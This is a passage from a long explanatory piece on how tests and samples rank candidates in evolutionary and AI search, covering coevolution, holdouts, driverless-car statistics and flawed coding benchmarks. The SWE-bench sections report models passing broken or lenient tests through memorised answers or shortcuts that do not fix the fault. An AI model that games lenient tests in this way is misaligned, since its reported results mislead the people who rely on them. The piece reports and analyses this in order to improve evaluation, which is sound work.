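A new candidate adds up to 2n pairs to a group of n, because it may beat each existing candidate somewhere and lose to each somewhere else. Here that makes six new pairs. The old tests already show that A and B can beat D. Carrying 5 kg at a grip of 0.15 shows that D can beat all three of the others, and carrying 40 kg at 0.8 shows that C can beat D. The firm now has four tests, which are complete for these four controllers:

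| Controller | 80 kg, grip 0.8 | 20 kg, grip 0.3 | 5 kg, grip 0.15 | 40 kg, grip 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The firm can't call these tests complete for the whole search, because the next edit may produce a controller with an advantage that none of them reveals.

### Finding the tests and trusting the results

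The proof shows that the right tests exist but does not identify them. In the example, the firm could work them out from the controllers' limits, but it would not normally know those limits. If it had found no test on which D beats A, A would appear to dominate D, and the firm could not tell whether no such test existed or it had failed to find one.

Someone also has to define T. If the firm's simulator cannot represent water, a set of tests can be complete for everything the simulator can produce and still leave out wet floors. Whether anyone can list all the relevant contexts is a separate problem.

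The proof also assumes that a candidate always gets the same result on the same test. Suppose one controller has a 95% chance of passing each test and a worse one has a 90% chance. On any one test, there is a 4.5% chance that the worse controller passes and the better one fails. If this happens even once, the better controller no longer dominates the worse one, and over 100 tests the chance of that is about 99%. Repeating each test would reduce this problem but multiply the amount of testing.

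Even with perfect tests, dominance doesn't account for how often a context arises or how much a failure in it matters. A and B are incomparable in the example, so the ranking gives the firm no reason to prefer either. Yet A is better if most loads weigh over 60 kg, and B is better if the warehouse handles small parcels and its floors are often wet. A complete set also preserves only the order of results, not the size of the differences. A pass/fail test would record the same failure whether B stops safely when a load is too heavy or A knocks over a shelf when the grip is too low, as each might.

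Dominance also settles fewer comparisons as the number of different tests grows. If two controllers each had an even chance of passing each of k independent tests, the probability that the first dominated the second would be

(3/4)ᵏ − (1/2)ᵏ

Suppose two candidates each have a 50% chance of passing each test, and all results are independent. The chance that the first passes every test the second passes, and at least one more, is about 21% for five tests but only 0.3% for 20. Real tests overlap in what they measure, so this chance would usually fall more slowly as tests are added, but a search may still have to keep many candidates that it can't rank.

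### Evolving the tests

Coevolution can find informative tests for candidates that keep changing. *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning* (Williams, 2004) traces the method to Danny Hillis's 1990 work. Hillis evolved sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order) together with lists of numbers for them to sort. Networks gained fitness by sorting the lists correctly, and groups of lists gained fitness when a network failed to sort them. This search found a smaller correct network than standard evolution did.

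Rewarding tests for being difficult can make them useless, however. No controller can carry 100 kg across a floor with no grip, so that test would get the highest score for difficulty but couldn't be used to tell which controller is better. Williams calls this loss of gradient. It can also happen when the candidates get so far ahead that they all pass every test.

De Jong and Pollack's method, DELPHI, rewards tests for separating candidates instead. Each ordered pair of candidates is an objective for the tests, and a test meets that objective if the first candidate does better on it than the second. A new test replaces its parent only if it separates every pair that the parent did and at least one more. A new candidate can replace an old one only if it dominates the old one on the current tests.

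De Jong and Pollack tried DELPHI on an artificial problem in which each candidate is a list of five numbers, all of which should increase. Selection is based only on test results, not on the numbers directly. Each test is also a list of five numbers, and it checks a candidate only at the position of the test's own highest number. If the tests all come to check the same two or three positions, candidates can do well without increasing their other numbers. De Jong and Pollack made this more likely by setting up mutation so that 86% of the changes that raised one number lowered another, usually by more.

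The experiments measured progress by a candidate's lowest number, which can't keep rising if the search neglects any of the five numbers. Averaged over 100 runs, the lowest number rose steadily only with DELPHI and a close variant. The other methods kept tests for only some of the numbers, and their candidates got worse.

DELPHI's strictness is also a weakness. In *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, de Jong later rounded each number down to the nearest 0.25 before testing, so most small improvements no longer changed any result. A candidate then had to gain several small improvements before it could dominate another, but DELPHI rejected the intermediate steps and failed on this version of the problem.

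### Tests that a search discards too soon

A search can also lose an ability by discarding a test that seems redundant. Suppose that all the current controllers pass a wet-floor test and fail a heavy-load test. The wet-floor test no longer separates any of them, so the search drops it. If the search then finds a controller that can carry heavy loads but skids on wet floors, that controller dominates the others on the remaining test and replaces them, leaving none that can drive on wet floors. De Jong gives an abstract version of this example with two tests, A and B.

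Keeping every candidate and every test would prevent this, but it would take a lot of computing resources. De Jong considered keeping several layers of candidates and the tests that separate the layers. The second layer holds the candidates that would be undominated if the first layer were removed. He found that no fixed number of layers is enough, because for any number, some sequence of new candidates and tests makes the archive forget something.

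His solution, the Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive, removes some candidates but keeps every test it adds. It adds a test if the test helps show that a new candidate is worth keeping, or if it is the first to defeat a new candidate. It admits a candidate if no archived candidate dominates it or has exactly the same results, and removes a candidate only when another dominates it on all the archived tests.

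These rules guarantee that if one candidate can pass a certain set of archived tests, the archive will always contain a candidate that can pass the whole set. When the archive removes a candidate, the one that dominates it does at least as well on every test.

Every candidate that enters the archive passes some combination of tests that no single earlier candidate passed. If an earlier candidate had passed all the tests that the newcomer passes, it would have matched or dominated the newcomer, and the newcomer would not have entered.

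On the rounded problem, the archive made steady progress where DELPHI had failed, although it was slower than DELPHI on the original version. The same search performed worse without the archive. The archive of candidates stayed small, but the archive of tests kept growing, and de Jong left open how to limit its size while losing as little reliability as possible. A layered version made sustained progress on the same problem with small archives, but it did not have the guarantee.

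For the warehouse firm, the protection would begin only once the archive included a wet-floor test. Before then, the original controller could lose its wet-floor routine without the archive recording the loss. The guarantee also does not produce a single controller with every skill.

As the archive grows, each new candidate also takes more trials to evaluate. *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* (Garbus, Willkens and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating some of the results from how the relatives of a candidate and a test performed against each other. This could save the firm many trials, but the estimates could be wrong when an edit changes behaviour abruptly. If a controller has just lost its wet-floor routine, its relatives' results would suggest that the routine still works.

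### Cycles and unusual tests

When candidates and tests coevolve, both can change constantly without making lasting progress. For example, the candidates may evolve to pass test A but not test B, so the tests shift towards B. The candidates then evolve to pass B but lose the ability to pass A, and the tests shift back. Each population keeps improving against the current version of the other, but the candidates repeatedly gain and lose the same abilities.

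This happened in several early experiments on a task for *cellular automata*, rows of cells that all update by the same local rule. The task, as Pagie and Mitchell describe it in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, is to decide whether a string of 149 zeros and ones contains more zeros or more ones. Each cell's update depends only on its own digit and those of the three neighbours on either side, and every cell must end up with the majority digit. The simplest rules always give the same answer. When most rules answered "zero", the strings evolved to contain more ones, and when the rules switched to "one", the strings evolved to contain more zeros.

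Pagie and Mitchell avoided lasting cycles by placing 900 rules and 900 strings on a grid and testing each rule on only the nine nearest strings. Different parts of the grid could then hold different strategies. A string scored points when the rule at its location misclassified it, and more points if its majority was clear, which selected against strings that were nearly impossible to classify.

They ran this search 100 times and compared it with 100 runs in which each generation received new random strings. The coevolving search produced a high-quality strategy in 86 runs, compared with 2 for random strings. Most runs with random strings stopped at a cruder strategy that, for example, classifies a string as mostly ones if it contains a long enough block of ones. In the coevolving runs, strings of mostly zeros evolved a misleading block of ones, which created selection pressure for rules that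 used a better method.

In a third version, only the proportion of ones evolved, and the computer generated a new random arrangement each time. The strings could no longer evolve misleading blocks, and only 23 of 100 runs found a high-quality strategy. But the best of these strategies in each run correctly classified 80% of random strings on average, compared with 76% for those from the fully coevolving search. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the evolved strings were so unusual that adapting to them made the rules somewhat less accurate in general.

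Coevolution changes p(c), the share of trials in each context, in the score s(x) = Σ p(c) · r(x, c) while the search runs. This can help the search get past a mediocre solution, but the resulting shares may poorly reflect how often the contexts arise in use. If the firm evolved its test floors this way, it could get a robot that is good at avoiding traps but slightly worse on ordinary floors. It could instead evolve the tests early in the search and finish with a more typical mixture, although Pagie and Mitchell did not try this.

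### When fewer tests work better

Using every available test doesn't always help a search find a candidate that passes them all. Pagie and Hogeweg (1997) evolved formulas to match a mathematical function, which HeuristicLab, a software package for evolutionary search, gives as

F(x, y) = 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴)

The tests were 676 points on a 26 by 26 grid, and a correct formula had to come within 0.01 of the function at every point. One version of the search scored each formula by its average error on all 676 points. Another used nine points, which evolved towards places where the formulas did badly, and a third used nine random points.

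Williams later repeated the experiment with more runs and added two methods. One averaged a formula's errors over the whole evolving population of 2,500 test points, many of them duplicates. The other used all 676 points with implicit fitness sharing. These are the numbers of runs that produced a correct formula that lasted at least 50 generations, with Williams's figures converted from percentages:

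| How the search scored a formula | Pagie and Hogeweg | Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Nine evolving points | 9 of 20 | 39 of 50 |
| Nine random points | 7 of 20 | 7 of 50 |
| All 676 points | 0 of 20 | 0 of 50 |
| All 2,500 evolving points | Not tried | 26 of 50 |
| All 676 points with shared credit | Not tried | 6 of 50 |

Pagie and Hogeweg thought that testing on a few points let a formula improve in one region without being penalized for errors elsewhere until the test points moved. With all 676 points, a change that greatly improved one region but damaged another could lower the average. In Williams's runs, testing on all the points produced small adjustments to existing formulas but no large jumps. Pagie and Hogeweg also found that the formulas from sparse tests did better on a much denser set of points.

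The small number of tests can't be the whole explanation, since the version with 2,500 evolving points succeeded in about half its runs. Williams traced the difference between 9 of 20 and 39 of 50 successful runs to the starting points. The original experiment started all the test points at the same place, while Williams scattered them. When Williams used the original arrangement, the success rate was similar to the original. The different results for random points remain unexplained, even though Pagie helped check the method, so it is uncertain how much of the advantage came from using few points and how much from letting them evolve.

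None of this contradicts de Jong and Pollack's proof. The search with all 676 points averaged the errors instead of comparing formulas by dominance. Also, the proof concerns how accurately tests rank the candidates that exist, and even an accurate ranking may not lead a search to the intermediate steps it needs. The firm might therefore do better to evolve its controllers on a few changing floors and use the full set of tests only to choose the final controller.

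### Environments that grow with the search

Coevolution can also generate whole environments. In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET, which evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and paired each course with a controller that trained on it. POET created new courses by altering old ones, for example widening a gap or raising a stump. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the existing controllers. Among these, it gave priority to the courses that differed most from earlier ones.

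POET also tried controllers on one another's courses and transferred a controller whenever it did better than the one already there. The transfers helped because a skill learned on one course could be what another required. When the researchers trained new controllers from scratch on some of the hardest courses POET had solved, the controllers failed.

Requiring a middle level of difficulty keeps the courses informative, but POET could vary only the features its designers had included in the description of a course. The description covered gaps, stumps, steps and the roughness of the ground. It did not cover how slippery the ground was, so POET could not have produced a wet floor however long it ran.

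Language models may widen the range of environments, because they can write the code for an environment instead of choosing values from a fixed list. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mentions COvolve, a system in which models write both the environments and the strategies that compete in them. The paper's own study keeps the environment fixed and lets the opponents change.

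### Coevolving opponents for language-model search

Li and colleagues evolved programs for a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of three boats. Their system, FAMOU, started from four handwritten strategies and had a language model rewrite whole programs of 500 to 1,700 lines. Each new champion joined the pool of opponents that later candidates faced.

FAMOU also doubled the weight of the opponent that the champion performed worst against. With five equally weighted opponents, that opponent's weight would rise from 20% of the score to 40%, and each of the others would fall from 20% to 15%. Doubling the same opponent's weight again would leave 5% for each of the others, so later champions could play worse against them.

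The researchers compared FAMOU with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which kept the same opponents throughout. Each system ran three times for 400 rounds with each of two language models. The final programs then played 20 games against each of ten opponents, five of which had not taken part in the search. Three of the win rates against known opponents below are calculated from the overall averages:

| System | Language model | Known opponents | New opponents |
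|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against the opponents it had trained on but won only about a third of its games against new ones. Results against a fixed set of opponents were therefore misleading about which programs were stronger. The systems ran for the same number of rounds, but FAMOU used more computing because it played extra games to check its champions.

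It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the changing opponents. Li and colleagues removed parts of FAMOU in single runs with Gemini and measured a score combining win rates and winning margins. The full system scored 0.521. The score was 0.450 without new opponents, 0.424 without the extra weight on the hardest one, and 0.385 without the longer checks of 20 games per opponent. With all three removed it was 0.432, higher than with only the longer checks removed. One run per version isn't enough to distinguish such effects from chance, and win rates declined by a statistically significant amount only when the longer checks or all three parts were removed.

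The longer checks were necessary because the quick scores used during the search were very noisy. FAMOU first played each candidate three times against each opponent. In preliminary trials, the correlation between the ranking from these games and the ranking from 20 to 40 games was only 0.11, not distinguishable from zero. With scores this noisy, a search for tests that separate candidates would find many differences due only to chance.

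The programs also had no simple order of strength. When the researchers played the evolved programs against one another, OpenEvolve's programs beat ShinkaEvolve's with DeepSeek, despite doing worse against the ten standard opponents. A different set of opponents could therefore have produced a different ranking.

FAMOU's program later entered a 2026 competition, where it placed first in the round-robin on real boats and third in the simulation. These results are encouraging because Li and colleagues had not chosen the other entrants. But all the new opponents played the same game by the same rules, so we can't infer much from the results about how the program would cope with a strong current or a boat that had lost its steering.

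## What a sample of contexts can show about the rest

The firm can't prove that its tests are complete, but it can use a random sample of deliveries to estimate how often a controller will fail on deliveries it never tested, just as a pollster can estimate a country's opinion from a thousand people chosen at random. The estimate is an average over all deliveries, so the firm may learn very little from it about any one kind of floor.

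### The margin of error for a whole search

Suppose the firm draws n deliveries at random from all the work its robots do and records the share that a controller completes. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this share differs from the controller's true success rate by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

A search tests many controllers and keeps the best, so the winner may just have been lucky. With M controllers, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most M times as large. If the firm accepts a total risk of δ, then

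2M·e^(−2nε²) = δ, so ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M scores, including the winner's, is within ε of the true rate. For 10,000 controllers, 1,000 deliveries and δ = 0.05, ε is about 8 percentage points. If the winner completed 97% of the sample, its true rate is therefore at least about 89%. These are the margins for other numbers, in percentage points:

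| Deliveries tested | 1 controller | 10,000 controllers | 1 million controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The formula does not include the number of possible contexts, so it holds even if there are infinitely many. Testing more controllers widens the margin only slightly because M is inside a logarithm. To halve the margin, though, the firm must test four times as many deliveries.

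The formula also requires independent samples. If the firm takes all 1,000 deliveries from one rainy week, they share the same weather, so the firm learns much less about floor conditions than it would from 1,000 independent deliveries.

The mix of contexts must also stay the same. A controller that completes every dry delivery and fails every wet one has a 99% success rate if one delivery in a hundred is wet. In a new warehouse where one in five is wet, its rate is 80%, no matter how many deliveries the firm tested in the old warehouse. The controller's own behavior can also change the mix, as the Gomoku program's did when it learned to build open fours.

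Finally, the firm must fix the M controllers before it tests any of them. An evolutionary search breaks this condition because it uses each round's scores to produce the next controllers.

### Contexts too rare to appear

A context that occurs once in 10,000 deliveries will probably not appear in a sample of 1,000. The chance that it is absent is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The firm would need to sample about 30,000 random deliveries for a 95% chance of seeing the context at least once. A behaviour can decay under selection because its context is rare, and that rarity also makes the decay hard to detect.

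Always failing in this context lowers a controller's true success rate by only 0.01 percentage points, far less than the 8-point margin. That may not matter if failure means a late parcel, but it does if the robot hits someone.

Rare contexts can also make up a substantial share of the total. Suppose a firm handles 1,000 kinds of unusual delivery, each making up one delivery in 10,000, so together they make up 10% of its deliveries. A random sample of 1,000 deliveries would include about 95 of these kinds. The 905 kinds missing from the sample would still make up about 9% of the firm's deliveries.

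The firm can estimate this unseen share without knowing how many kinds there are. If N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, the estimate is

unseen share ≈ N₁ / n

The statistician I. J. Good published this formula in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. To see why it works, let pᵢ be the share of all deliveries that belong to kind i. That kind is missing from the sample with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected unseen share is

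Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Kind i appears exactly once with probability n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities gives the expected value of N₁, and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent, which hardly matters in a large sample. In the example, about 90 kinds would appear exactly once, and 90/1,000 is 9%.

The kinds that appear once also roughly indicate how a controller will do on the unseen kinds. If a controller that the firm chose in advance fails on 18 of the 90, it will probably fail on about a fifth of the unseen deliveries, and those failures would make up about 1.8% of all deliveries. This estimate does not work if the search used the same sample to select controllers, because the search may have fixed the failures on those 90 kinds without improving anything else.

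The estimate also depends on how the firm sorts its deliveries. If it uses only two kinds, wet and dry, it will soon have seen both, and the unseen share will be zero. If it records the exact load, route and traffic, every delivery will be the only one of its kind, and the estimate will be 100%.

### What a clean record shows

For a controller that the firm has already chosen, a run of deliveries without any failures gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality does. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

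n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 deliveries without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. If it tested 10,000 controllers and picked one that had no failures, the 3 becomes ln(10,000/0.05), or about 12, and the limit rises to 1.2%.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive

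3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

This figure is a minimum, because real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. If its death rate were actually 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a difference at the usual level of significance. Smaller differences take more miles to detect, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

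Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles because they are more common. By the same calculation, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to demonstrate a match with the human injury rate, and 1.6 million without a reported crash would be enough for the crash rate.

Ten years later, Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has almost reached the minimum distance. In September 2026 it published a safety analysis covering more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reported 82% fewer crashes that caused injury, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

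These miles do not settle the question about deaths, however. Waymo explained in its March 2026 FAQ that it did not report fatal crashes separately because it had not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Most of its research also combines the miles of successive software versions. The combined record describes the company's past driving well, but the rule of three applies to one fixed controller, and a new version might have a different failure rate. The data also cover a limited mix of contexts, since the cities had no appreciable snowfall.

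City-level figures show how little a clean record can mean over a short distance. In Waymo's data up to March 2026, three areas had no crashes that caused serious injury or death. The last three columns of this table are calculated from its mileage and its estimates for human drivers:

| Area | Driverless miles | Crashes expected from human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have none | Highest rate per million miles under the rule of three |
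|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 7.8 | 0.04% | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 2.7 | 7% | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 1.2 | 29% | 0.56 |

The human rates in these areas are 0.15, 0.17 and 0.23 crashes per million miles. Only the Los Angeles record is long enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had no such crashes over the same distance almost a third of the time. The evidence is strong over all five areas together, because human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes and Waymo had about three.

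An outside study supports the finding for more common crashes. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but the difference varied widely by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

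The researchers also had to decide what counted as a crash. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined, across several companies, were serious enough for a person to report. Only Waymo had disclosed its driverless mileage, so they couldn't calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

### Testing rare contexts on purpose

If the firm knows that wet floors can be a problem, it can test them directly. Suppose one delivery in 10,000 takes place on a wet floor. The firm would need about 10 million random deliveries to collect 1,000 wet ones, but it could instead pour water on the test course and run 1,000 wet trials. It would then know the controller's success rate on wet floors to within 4.3 points. To estimate the overall rate, it could weight the wet and dry success rates by how often each kind of floor occurs.

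Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with methods such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios, though they warn that uncertainty will remain. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of the human drivers. The simulated system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

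The reconstructions provide evidence about deaths before more people die. But they include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't show whether the system would cause crashes that a human driver would have avoided. They also rely on the company's own simulator. Poured water has a similar limitation, because it might not behave like the oily film under a leaking forklift.

### Reusing the same tests

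A small example shows how badly the firm can mislead itself by building new candidates from old scores.

Suppose the firm wants a rule that tells wet floors from dry ones in photographs. It has 1,000 test photographs, half of them of wet floors, and 1,000 rules that answer at random. The best rule will probably get about 55% right by luck. That is about 5 points above the 50% expected from random answers, which is within the 7.3-point margin the formula gives for 1,000 rules.

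Now the firm uses the scores to make a new rule. It reverses the answers of every rule that scored below 50%, then has all 1,000 rules vote on each photograph. The rules now average slightly over 51% on the test photographs. The vote combines these accidental advantages, so it gets about 79% right. On new photographs it will still be right only half the time. The 29-point error is about four times the margin, and it arose because the firm built the final rule after seeing the scores.

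One way to repair the formula is to let M count every candidate the search could have produced. Suppose the search produces four variants in each of 100 rounds and keeps one, with its random choices fixed in advance. Depending on the scores, it could then end with any of 4¹⁰⁰ winners. With M = 4¹⁰⁰ and 1,000 tests, the margin is about 27 points. A language model that reads which tests a program failed, and why, gets more information than a choice among four variants provides, so the margin could be wider.

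These margins describe the worst case, and reuse often does less damage. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had long used to compare image classifiers. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test carried over to the new one. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old photographs, the later models should have lost much of their lead.

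Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were slightly harder than the originals, even though they had tried to follow the original procedure. A small difference in how they collected the photographs seems to have mattered more than years of reusing the original test. An automated search that reacts to thousands of scores could adapt to its tests much more than researchers did over those years, as the reversals on private contest tests in EvoTrace suggest.

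The firm can protect itself with a *holdout*, a second random sample that it does not use during the search. The winner is fixed once the search ends, so M is 1 and the margin for 1,000 deliveries returns to 4.3 points. If the firm instead compares ten finalists on the holdout, the margin is 5.5 points.

This protection weakens if the firm looks at the holdout results, changes the search and tries again. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial solution in 2015. A program compares a candidate's score on the ordinary tests with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns only the ordinary score. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. This reveals little about the holdout unless the search has begun to overfit, so the firm can use the same holdout many more times. The firm must still replace the holdout once the two scores have differed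 enough times.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Even with a perfect holdout, the firm may have several controllers with the same score and no reason to prefer one. Suppose two of them each complete 97% of the held-out deliveries, but only one still has its wet-floor routine. Both estimates are right, but the controller without the routine is much more dangerous in a warehouse with a leaking roof.

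In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues showed that this happens with neural networks. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. To detect this, they trained models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. They then ran *stress tests*, which check particular behaviours that matter in practice.

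Models with equivalent held-out scores got different results on the stress tests, so the training procedure had left the tested behaviour partly to chance. If every model had got worse by the same amount, the stress tests might just have been harder.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that requiring the right behaviour need not lower the held-out score. If several controllers perform equally well on dry floors, the firm can use a few wet trials to choose among them without losing any dry-floor performance, unlike in the example where wet and dry driving competed for the same computing time. But the firm would still have to know that wet floors were worth testing.

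The networks in these experiments are at least six years old, so they can't show how much current systems vary. However, among Li and colleagues' 2026 capture-the-flag programs, two systems similarly did about equally well against known opponents but very differently against new ones. This is weaker evidence of underspecification than the earlier experiments, because the search had used the known opponents and the two systems differed in much more than a random seed.

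### When the tests are wrong

A larger sample makes the firm's estimate of the test score, s(x) = Σ p(c) · r(x, c), more precise. Random sampling accounts for the distribution of contexts, p(c), but does not correct any fault in the scoring rule, r(x, c).

OpenAI found many such faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies used to compare their models. Each task comes from a real bug in public software. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its fix. Three software engineers had reviewed each task before it entered the set.

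According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution and rejected other correct ones. For example, one set of tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a working repair failed if the model had chosen another name.
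- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that were difficult for its model. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. That is still a large number, since the top-scoring model at the time, at 80.9%, failed only about 95 tasks. If many of those were among the 82, a higher score might mainly have shown that a model was better at guessing what the faulty tests required.

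A model could also pass such tests if it had been trained on the answers. The tasks and their solutions are public, and every model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the version of the software that introduced the parameter.

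A holdout can also fail if the language model that writes the controllers was trained on the tests. This may happen when the firm takes its tests from public sources, even if it keeps them out of the search.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

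The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of its 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. In a separate review, software engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

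The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could score at most 70% by passing every sound task, so at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones. A model can pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement or by already knowing it. Some tests also accept incomplete repairs, so a model may pass without fixing the fault.

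Tests that are too lenient are particularly easy to miss. The audit of SWE-bench Verified started with tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that rejected correct work but not tests that accepted bad work. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers identified lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the review by AI agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI has its own models to promote, but it published examples from the first audit that others can check, and the second audit contradicted OpenAI's own advice.

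A lenient test can do more harm to a search than a strict test can. Although a strict test may remove a good candidate, the search will favor any shortcut that passes a lenient one, such as the empty list that GenProg's test accepted.

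## Whether the relevant contexts can be listed in advance

OpenAI's reviewers could find faulty tests by reading them, but reading the tests can't reveal which ones are missing. The warehouse firm might try to avoid gaps by listing every floor, load and obstacle that its robots could meet. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives a philosophical argument which implies that any such list would be incomplete, however long the firm worked on it.

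### New uses for ordinary objects

The argument starts from *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with particular goals and abilities. A flight of steps takes a person to the next floor but stops a robot on wheels. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of water. It is so thick to a single-celled paramecium that the paramecium has to drill through it. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body instead.

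Roli and colleagues want to show that no computer program can have truly general intelligence. Their claims also yield an argument about metrics:

1. Whether something is useful or dangerous depends on an agent's goals, abilities and surroundings.
2. Nobody can list all these uses and dangers in advance.
3. A metric scores only what its designer specified.
4. Therefore, no finite set of metrics covers everything that matters in the world.

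The evidence that uses can't be listed comes from everyday objects. A screwdriver can tighten a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can become a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Roli and colleagues call the number of uses *indefinite*, meaning that nobody can know them all beforehand, whether or not there are infinitely many. They add that one use doesn't follow from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so knowing that an engine block makes a good one isn't enough to deduce that its corners will break a coconut.

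Jaeger and colleagues say that organisms live in a "large world", where few problems are well defined, while a program works in a "small world" that its programmer has already divided into objects and rules. They doubt that any formula could pick out the relevant features of a large world, because the features that matter in different situations have no property in common. A procedure that searched for them would also need limits on where to look, and setting those limits would again require deciding what is relevant.

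Roli and colleagues make their claim about metrics in reply to the objection that neural networks seem to discover patterns nobody defined. They argue that the designers still choose the training conditions and the function that measures success. They make a similar point about Avida, a platform for evolving digital organisms, whose programs can evolve into parasites or exploit new sources of food only because the set-up already allowed for these possibilities. Such a system, they say, is like a box of Lego, whose bricks fit together in an enormous number of ways. But if someone can also cut and tape the bricks, nobody can say in advance what the pieces will be.

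It is hard to dispute that uses and dangers depend on the agent, or that any list of them will be incomplete. The conclusion that metrics can't capture them all is less certain, because a metric doesn't have to contain a list.

### Scoring the outcome

The firm could give a controller points for every parcel that arrives undamaged and deduct points for any injury or breakage, whatever the cause. This rule applies to a robot that skids on spilled oil or gets tangled in a banner, even if the firm never thought of oil or banners. A metric can therefore give the right score in contexts that nobody listed in advance.

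Natural selection works this way, and Jaeger and colleagues rely on it in their own account of bacteria. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from some poisons without being aware of what it is doing. They attribute its ability to tell good from bad to trial and error over countless generations. Survival and reproduction determined which responses persisted, without any list of chemicals drawn up in advance.

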